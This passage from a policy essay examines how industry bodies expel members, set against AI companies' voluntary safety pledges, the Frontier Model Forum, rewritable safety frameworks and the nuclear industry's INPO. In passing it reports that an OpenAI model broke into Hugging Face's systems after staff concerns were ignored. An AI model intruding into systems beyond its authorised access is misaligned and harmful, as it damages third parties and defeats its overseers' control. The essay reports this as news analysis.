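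An expelled member may also sue for breach of contract if the body ignored its own bylaws. Copeland (1986), in *Expulsion of Members by Agricultural Cooperatives*, describes a farmer's relationship with a cooperative as a mixture of contract, business and membership interests. Courts often treat the bylaws as the contract. A body whose bylaws promise three warnings should therefore give all three, even when the member's guilt is obvious.

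The boycott cases do not require an internal appeal, but one is still worth having. Reviewers who took no part in the first decision may catch a mistake before it leads to a lawsuit, and a judge has less reason to intervene after their review. However, an appeal can delay expulsion, as the Alpine Securities case showed. When waiting would be dangerous, a body can suspend the member during the appeal, provided that it soon gives the member a hearing.

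European law has similar requirements. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including decisions by trade associations. In *Gøttrup-Klim* (1994), which concerned a Danish farm-supply cooperative, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule excluding members who also belong to a competitor can be lawful if it goes no further than the cooperative needs to function properly and keep its bargaining power. In 2023 the same court ruled against the International Skating Union, which could ban skaters for life if they entered competitions it had not authorised. The Union both organised events and decided who could compete in rival ones, without sufficiently clear and objective limits on its power.

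### What a body can announce

An association that announces why it expelled a company also risks a defamation suit. In the United States a true statement is not defamatory, but the association may have to spend years in court defending what it said. The New York Stock Exchange argued in *Silver* that disclosing its reasons and sources could expose it and its informants to lawsuits. The Court answered that the law gives such statements a "qualified privilege", which generally protects people who speak in good faith to those with a legitimate interest in the subject. The Exchange could also limit its risk by holding the hearing in private.

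An association can lose this protection if it spreads an accusation more widely than necessary, so a letter to members is safer than a press release. But such a letter does not reach customers or neighbours. The chemical distributors' refusal to name the companies they removed would make sense as a precaution against defamation suits, though it also spared the association embarrassment.

The risk is smaller for a procedural breach, which the association can prove from its own files, than for an accusation that a company endangered its neighbours, which may take expert witnesses and a long trial to prove. But a body that investigates carefully can manage the risk. FSC names the companies it has expelled and publishes its grounds, and FINRA publishes its disciplinary actions every month.

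### Does competition law explain the lack of expulsions?

King and Lenox argue that antitrust law limits what competitors may do to one another. Their argument is convincing for fines and for agreements not to trade with an offender, but it explains the chemical industry's lack of expulsions less well, since the chemical distributors and the forest association both removed members under the same law. The American Chemistry Council would also have had a good defence for expelling a member, because most chemical firms did business without belonging to it, so membership was hardly essential to competing.

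The Council therefore probably had more freedom to expel members than a purely legal explanation suggests. The dues, coverage and influence it would have lost by expelling them better explain its record. Legal caution may still have mattered, because an association's lawyers are more likely to be blamed for a lawsuit than for a member that stayed too long.

Competition law may influence why bodies expel members more than whether they do. When an association removes a company for refusing an audit, it applies an objective rule and can state the reason with little fear of a defamation suit. If the American Chemistry Council had expelled the three flame-retardant makers in 2012, its members would have had to judge disputed claims about what those companies told legislators. The companies could then have accused other chemical makers of using the dispute to harm competitors. This difference in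 legal risk gives associations another reason to punish procedural breaches and overlook substantive ones.

### AI companies that agree on safety limits

In AI, the legal dispute has so far concerned the safety agreements themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. He wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The following day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

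On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They say this reduced the value of their subscriptions (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). They are asking for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

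The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of executives' public statements and press reports. They cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as a sign that the companies understood the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the Fashion Guild's defeat suggests that sincerity alone would not make an illegal agreement lawful. Each company may lawfully slow down on its own, so the plaintiffs have to prove that the companies agreed to do it together. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims yet.

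In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence for limiting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had told its members not to compete on price for design work, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed with each other to slow research could face the same objection. A promise to run a particular safety test is easier to defend, because the companies can still compete on price, quality and speed.

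Federal officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations while also asking for an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has also dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

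Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted an antitrust exemption, and the White House accord would not substitute for one. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that companies gain no immunity when officials merely know of an agreement and tacitly approve it. The signatories would need a law, or at least a formal statement that the government did not plan to sue, though such a statement would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

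Many competition lawyers think the companies can do a good deal without an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One thought a standards organisation might be able to address safety concerns under current law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber chose the experts and did not say how many replied, so their answers are better evidence of the arguments lawyers make than of how common each view is.

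Several respondents suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The agencies do not seem to have published any guidance specifically on AI safety agreements, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under a 2004 law, organisations that develop voluntary standards through an open process with a right of appeal can limit their liability to actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they notify the government. This protection does not cover the companies that take part.

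An AI body could probably expel a company for refusing an agreed safety test without much legal risk, as long as the company could do business without being a member. The risk would increase if large customers, insurers or cloud providers began to require membership. The planned AI standards authority would then control something developers need to compete, and without government oversight it would lack FINRA's legal protection. Expelling a company for releasing a model sooner than its rivals wanted would be even riskier, because a court might decide that the rule itself was illegal, even if the hearing had been fair.

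## AI safety pledges since 2023 and what happened when they were broken

None of the main safety pledges that frontier AI companies have made together since 2023 sets out penalties or a procedure for removing a company, so these pledges are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit over an expulsion.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Test models for dangers, protect them from theft, report on them publicly | Nobody in particular |
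| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 20 | Publish a safety framework; stop work on a model if its risks are intolerable | Each company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, board oversight | An auditor that the company hires |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Contributors, with no official list of signatories | Ten general principles | Nobody in particular |

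### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have both staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 conference paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, criticised the arrangement because nobody had created a way to monitor what the companies did.

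The July commitments covered only new models more powerful than the best in the industry, and the September commitments covered only new models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under either version, a company could release a slightly weaker model without testing it and not break its commitments.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contain the strongest promise of the four pledges. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out how the company would test for severe risks and respond to any it found, and it had to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed one. Companies agreed to explain how outsiders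 are involved, "if at all".

Meta signed the White House accord of September 2026, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed the accord and circulated a draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports relayed in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed to it. Neither company signed, although both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

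*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. This is a sensible structure, but every layer reports to the company, as the voluntary checks under Responsible Care did.

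In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nobody has said when the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract with one.

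It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed these deadlines, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps to lead the task force, and his agency can act against companies that mislead the public about their own conduct. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Commission, as Duball noted. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because of their complexity, and if he is right, the auditors will have difficulty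 too.

The Dumfries House Principles are much vaguer. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", prudence at the frontier, and human accountability where the stakes are highest. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff contributed, including Microsoft and Amazon, but does not call them signatories, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, does. Whether they signed hardly matters in practice, since a company could defend almost any decision as prudent. The chemical industry's promise of "ongoing reduction" in pollution has the same weakness.

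### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies had kept their pledges. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that used the commitments' own wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reports its models' limitations. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled disagreements.

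Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first, satisfying 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with four, partly because it had signed only five months before the cut-off. But the eight companies that signed in September 2023 had more than a year to publish something, and they averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company met the criterion on helping citizens understand AI.

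A company could score low without having broken its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed about themselves, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. However, at least one company scored positively on each of the three questions about weight security, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

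The scores can also be too generous to companies. Fourteen received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produced either. The four questions on labelling were worth 13 percentage points. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned its point on protecting children for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

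The wording of the commitments also made them hard to score. The two scorers agreed on 76% of their initial judgements, while two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. If careful readers with the same evidence disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a body trying to expel a company for breaking one of these promises would face a long argument about what the promise meant.

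The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. For instance, every company met the criterion for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies have good commercial reasons to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they have done to meet a pledge within six months of making it. Such disclosures would have made the study much easier and would distinguish new measures from existing ones.

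### Missed deadlines and late safety reports

The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, which is whether each company published a safety framework by February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, names 12 signatories with a published framework and six without: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

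METR's list is undated, but it includes an update to the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so it probably dates from August 2025 or later. The six companies were therefore at least about half a year late, though some may have published a framework since. Under the UN Global Compact's current rules, a company that late with its report would lose its listing. The Seoul commitments have no such rule, so the governments that announced them would have had to create one. Some of these companies may also have had little to report. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit.

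Companies could meet the deadline without keeping the promise. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and said it would finish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that the date had passed. xAI published the revised framework in August. By then it had also released Grok 4, its most powerful model at the time, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for this, and xAI published the report about six weeks after the model.

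The chemical association never used this kind of public peer pressure, since its members complained to one another in private. The pressure may have led xAI to publish sooner, although the company might have been about to publish anyway. It had no lasting effect on xAI's standing, and a year later Musk signed the White House accord alongside senior executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and it published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had described the March release as experimental, but critics argued that making a model available to the public counts as releasing it, even if the company calls it experimental. The Seoul commitments include public transparency but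 do not specify how soon after a release a company must publish a report. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The pledges gave no one the authority to settle these disputes about definitions.

Outsiders noticed all of these lapses because a document was missing, but what happens inside a company is much harder to see. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. In May 2024, after the team had broken up, Fortune cited people who knew its work in reporting that the team had never received anything close to that amount. More recently, The New York Times used internal emails to report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before one of the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models.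 Duball writes that, according to the newspaper, the company ignored those concerns. In both cases the public found out through insiders, and no auditor or fellow signatory appears to have played a part. A pledge has a low and unpredictable d if its breaches come to light only when employees talk.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies have a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. When it was founded, the Forum said it was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to take part in its work. It did not say what would happen if a member stopped meeting these conditions.

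The Forum works more like a technical institute than a tribunal. It publishes reports on subjects such as how to write a safety framework, and since 2025 its members have had an agreement to share information about weaknesses and threats in their models. Losing access to these useful services would inconvenience a company, but it could still train and sell models outside the Forum, as xAI does, so V is small.

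All six companies were still members at the end of 2024, a year and a half after the Forum began. Because it had so few members, the lack of expulsions is almost no evidence about whether it would be willing to expel one.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six Forum members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself helped companies satisfy a question about sharing information on risks, but that question is worth only about three percentage points, so it explains little of the gap. In the chemical industry, by contrast, dirtier companies were more likely to join the association.

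The Forum may have helped its members comply, since it wrote some of its reports partly for that purpose. A more likely explanation is that it recruited companies that already had large safety teams and published the most about their models. All six were also among the first seven companies to make the White House commitments, which suggests they were already keener than most on such promises. The scores measure only disclosure, because nobody collects data on the safety of AI models comparable to the government's figures on chemical emissions.

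### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

A company that writes its own rules can avoid breaking them by changing them first. The Seoul commitments allow this because each company controls the framework it publishes.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed the most. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. A later version added a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that required stricter security, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some employees with sophisticated means of stealing the model's weights. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to hold back a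 model whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

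The companies have a serious argument for these clauses. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may get the same dangerous models with worse safeguards, and the careful developer loses its influence over the technology. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping model training. Anthropic's call in September for all the leading developers to slow down is consistent with this view.

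A clause about rivals might even discourage the first company from skipping safeguards. Suppose skipping one would earn the company $100 million if its competitors kept theirs, but only $10 million if they soon followed. If it expects them to follow, it has much less to gain, so the clause reduces G, as defined earlier. But the deterrent is the threat of everyone's models becoming less safe, and most of the resulting harm would fall on the public.

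The argument that one more unsafe model adds only a little risk is weaker when several companies use it. Suppose the first unsafe model creates a 5% chance of a disaster and each further one adds one percentage point. Four more companies could each truthfully say they added little, but together they would raise the chance to 9%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk does not prevent this, because OpenAI would be judging only its own adjustment.

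Critics also object that the company that wants to release a model decides for itself whether a rival's behaviour justifies weaker rules, under the commercial pressure the rules were meant to resist. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had likewise loosened its rules after large competitors left. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of Anthropic's 2026 policy, praised its emphasis on public reporting but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

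Companies sometimes depart from a framework without changing their policy. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of required tests three days late. The company deserves credit for reporting this, and the disclosure suggests that someone inside was keeping track. But the breach was procedural and had no apparent effect on safety, so the disclosure is weak evidence that a company would report a breach that put a valuable release at risk.

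### The value of a public standard

Pledges have still produced new documents. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a safety framework by the time of the Seoul summit, compared with the 12 companies on METR's list. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline. The timing is good evidence that the pledge made them publish then, though they might have written something eventually without it. The Global Compact's reporting deadlines had a similar effect on companies that investors had written to.

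A published framework gives employees, journalists and investors something to hold a company to. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) argues this even of the Dumfries principles, which companies could find "quoted back at them later". The parliamentarians who wrote to Google could cite a promise it had signed, whereas without one they could only have expressed disapproval.

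Frameworks have also led companies to add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection against misuse for biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that required it. OpenAI took a similar precaution with an AI agent that July. Both companies accepted the burden of extra safeguards when they could have argued that the evidence was insufficient. These decisions are reasonable evidence that a framework can change how a company releases a model. They are weaker evidence that a framework would stop a release, since both companies still released their products.

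Voluntary rules can become a model for compulsory ones. California, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The White House accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation.

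The same pledge can also take the place of a law. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Wang and colleagues object to voluntary measures in general because a public promise can give the impression of significant action when a company has changed nothing. This danger is greatest when nobody can check the promise, so it is a stronger objection to the Dumfries principles than to the Seoul deadline.

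The accord's new dates are an improvement by this standard. Wang and colleagues recommended that pledges be specific, suit the companies that sign them and allow the public to verify compliance. The commitment to hire an external auditor by 31 December is specific, but it may suit OpenAI better than Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The published commitments also do not appear to require companies to disclose what their auditors may examine or what they find, so in January the public may be able to learn how many companies have hired auditors but not whether their models are any safer.

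## Nuclear operators, the planned AI standards authority and the problem of few members

Three companies are planning the AI standards authority, and six have signed the White House accord. When the American Chemistry Council had about 190 members, it could have expelled an average member and lost little dues income. If a body with three members expels one, it loses a third of its coverage and perhaps a third of its income.

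### Three equal members

Suppose three AI companies of equal size form a self-regulatory body. Following its safety rules costs each company $220 million a year, mostly through slower releases. Membership also makes customers and governments trust the industry more, which is worth $300 million a year to each company if all three belong. If that benefit shrinks in proportion to coverage, it drops to $200 million when one company is outside the body.

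While all three belong, each gains $80 million a year on balance. If they expel one, the remaining two each lose $20 million a year and would do better to close the body down. Larger groups with the same costs and benefits have more room to punish:

| Equal members at the start | Yearly gain for each remaining member after one expulsion | Expulsions possible while membership still pays |
|---|---|---|
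| 3 | −$20 million | 0 |
| 10 | $50 million | 2 |
| 30 | $70 million | 7 |

In the three-member body, the threat of expulsion is empty, and every member can work that out. The two honest members also have a reason to stay quiet about a cheat, because each keeps its $80 million as long as outsiders do not find out.

Having only three members also causes problems with funding and voting. If the body spends $90 million a year, each member pays $30 million. After an expulsion, the other two must pay $45 million each or cut the budget by a third. A withdrawal would leave the same shortfall, so a member can threaten to leave. The two companies that judge the third are its direct rivals. They may be too harsh, because a penalty could win them customers, or too lenient, because the company they judge this year may judge them next year. Harsh penalties would also invite a boycott lawsuit.

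The example leaves out the credibility a body might gain by expelling a famous member. If the expulsion impressed the public enough, the benefit to the remaining two members might rise instead of falling. But they would be risking the whole scheme on that reaction.

King and Lenox summarise the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups need penalties to prevent free riding, while in a small group one or two members may value the shared benefit enough to pay more than their share of the cost. They add that tests of the theory have had conflicting results. In the earlier example, a firm that spent $10 million on safety got back only $1 million as one of thirty equal firms, but it would get back $10 million as one of three. Having few members therefore makes a company more likely to behave well without any threat, but it also makes the threat of expulsion harder to believe.

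### Inspections and ratings in the nuclear industry

The closest precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial power reactor in the United States is a member. More than fifty utilities had joined by the early 1980s, but mergers have since left about two dozen operators. The largest, Constellation, runs about a fifth of the country's reactors, so INPO now has a milder version of the three-member problem.

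Nuclear operators share one another's losses more directly than chemical companies do. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance, the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires the operators of all other reactors to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches operators in the control room, follows maintenance crews and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, which is usually stricter than the legal minimum. INPO's inspectors check whether people follow the right procedures, whereas the chemical industry's auditors mostly checked whether a company had them. The inspectors present their findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

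*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how those ratings were used. King and Lenox single it out as a rare detailed study of an industry association regulating its members. At a closed annual meeting, INPO's president told chief executives how their plants compared. Executives whose plants had done badly had to hear this in front of the people whose opinions mattered in the industry. The chemical makers' ranking of 2000 was similar but was not based on comparable inspections.

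Poor ratings also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer jointly owned by the operators, covers damage to their plants. It requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires operators to carry this kind of insurance, normally at least $1.06 billion for each site. An operator that lost its INPO membership could therefore lose its insurance and then have trouble keeping its licence. No statute requires utilities to join INPO, but V, the value of membership, is close to the value of the plant.

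INPO does not appear to have expelled an operator in more than four decades, but with so few members, that is only weak evidence that it is reluctant to do so. Expulsion also seems unlikely to achieve much, because the plant would keep running until the NRC or the insurer acted, and INPO's inspectors could no longer visit it. INPO has milder options, including extra visits and letters to a utility's directors. An accrediting board, which includes people from outside the industry, can also put a plant's training programmes on probation. These graduated penalties keep the worst plants under inspection, whereas the chemical distributors' association could no longer monitor the companies it removed.

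### Peach Bottom

Those milder penalties had little effect at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the company's executives tolerated the criticism despite the pressure from their peers. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

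INPO became much tougher after the shutdown. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric an assessment that called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Pate blamed the company's senior management and doubted that its recovery plan would fix the problem. The assessment reached the NRC and the press. Within weeks the company's president had resigned and its chairman had announced an early retirement. The first of the two reactors did not restart until the spring of 1989.

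It is hard to say how much of this was INPO's doing. The NRC had already closed the plant, and each idle month cost Philadelphia Electric and its co-owners millions of dollars. A letter from an industry body about bad management had far more influence when the company needed a federal agency's permission to reopen. Rees, who called the NRC the "gorilla in the closet", stressed this point.

King and Lenox do not name the two plants whose assessments INPO gave to the NRC, one of which the NRC then ordered to shut down. Peach Bottom may be one of them, although the NRC ordered it to shut down before Pate's letter rather than after it. INPO made only two such disclosures in its first two decades, so it evidently saved this penalty for extreme cases, perhaps because utilities would have stopped speaking frankly to inspectors who often reported them.

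Rees concluded that INPO had made nuclear plants substantially safer. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or two a decade later, which supports his conclusion. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had their own financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but how much is unknown.

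Critics of INPO have objected most to its secrecy. Its evaluations are confidential, although NRC staff can read them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued for reports that INPO had given the NRC about events at plants. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold information that companies supply voluntarily and do not normally publish. The group also obtained leaked evaluations and argued that many of the problems in them were missing from the NRC's public reports. Confidentiality may make operators more candid, but it means the public must rely on the NRC to act on what INPO finds.

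Inspectors can also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic came to plan their own body

The idea of copying FINRA for AI quickly became popular. Thomas (2026), who proposed a federally supervised body of this kind in April, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance in June, and that Google's used the FINRA structure. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an American standards body and told Axios he wanted it operating before the end of the year.

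Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts, industry funding and federal oversight. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, as did Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick also supported the idea of a FINRA for AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

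Government oversight was then dropped from the plan. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's reporting, attributes this partly to Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who publicly opposed the public-private body that the White House was considering. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

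The three companies were already talking by mid-September, when The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported on their discussions. OpenAI soon confirmed the discussions. The details come from The Information's anonymous sources, and Stan noted that The Next Web had not verified the details.

| Feature | The plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI's public statement |
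| Name | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (tentative) | Anonymous sources |
| Launch | By the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Anonymous sources |
| Government oversight | None | Anonymous sources |
| Tasks | Support outside testing before release; set rules for reporting incidents; turn earlier voluntary pledges into working standards; set qualifications for auditors | Anonymous sources |
| Its own safety tests | Still under discussion | Anonymous sources |
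| Membership | Undecided | Anonymous sources |
| Penalties | Not set out | No public information |

The working group had also discussed possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Some of the people discussed had not been approached. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that the companies had contacted Krishnan about the job of chief executive. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was under consideration as a scientific adviser. A well-known leader could make it more embarrassing for a founder to ignore the authority, but would have only the power over founders that the authority's charter grants.

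As of early December, the three companies do not appear to have published a charter, membership list or penalties, or to have announced a launch date. The White House accord, which came five days after The Information's report, partly overlaps with their plan because it requires each signatory to hire an outside auditor, but it does not settle who is qualified to be one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from a rule requiring them, but the accord does leave this gap. The planned authority could fill it by setting qualifications, though the companies being audited would then run the body that decides who may audit them.

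### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

AI companies share some of the harm from one another's accidents. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which made the case for common standards more urgent, according to 李. A disaster that killed many people would probably bring new laws for every developer. After a less serious accident, though, customers who lose trust in one company's chatbot can quickly switch to another, so its rivals might gain. The Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents, but no law makes Google pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes.

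Rivalry among AI developers is a bigger obstacle. When INPO began, most nuclear utilities were regulated monopolies that sold power in separate territories and could usually pass the cost of safety improvements on to their customers, so they lost little by showing a neighbouring utility's engineers how they ran a plant. Leading AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and one of them can lose its lead if it is delayed by a few months. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubted that the companies could act together, because cutthroat competition seems "hard-coded" into technology executives.

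From the late 1990s, many American nuclear plants passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety at these plants did not get worse and by some measures may have improved. This suggests that competition need not ruin a system of peer inspection. But these operators had a strong reason to avoid accidents, since an idle reactor earns nothing, and INPO and the NRC kept inspecting them. By contrast, an AI company that skips a safety test may lose nothing and reach the market sooner.

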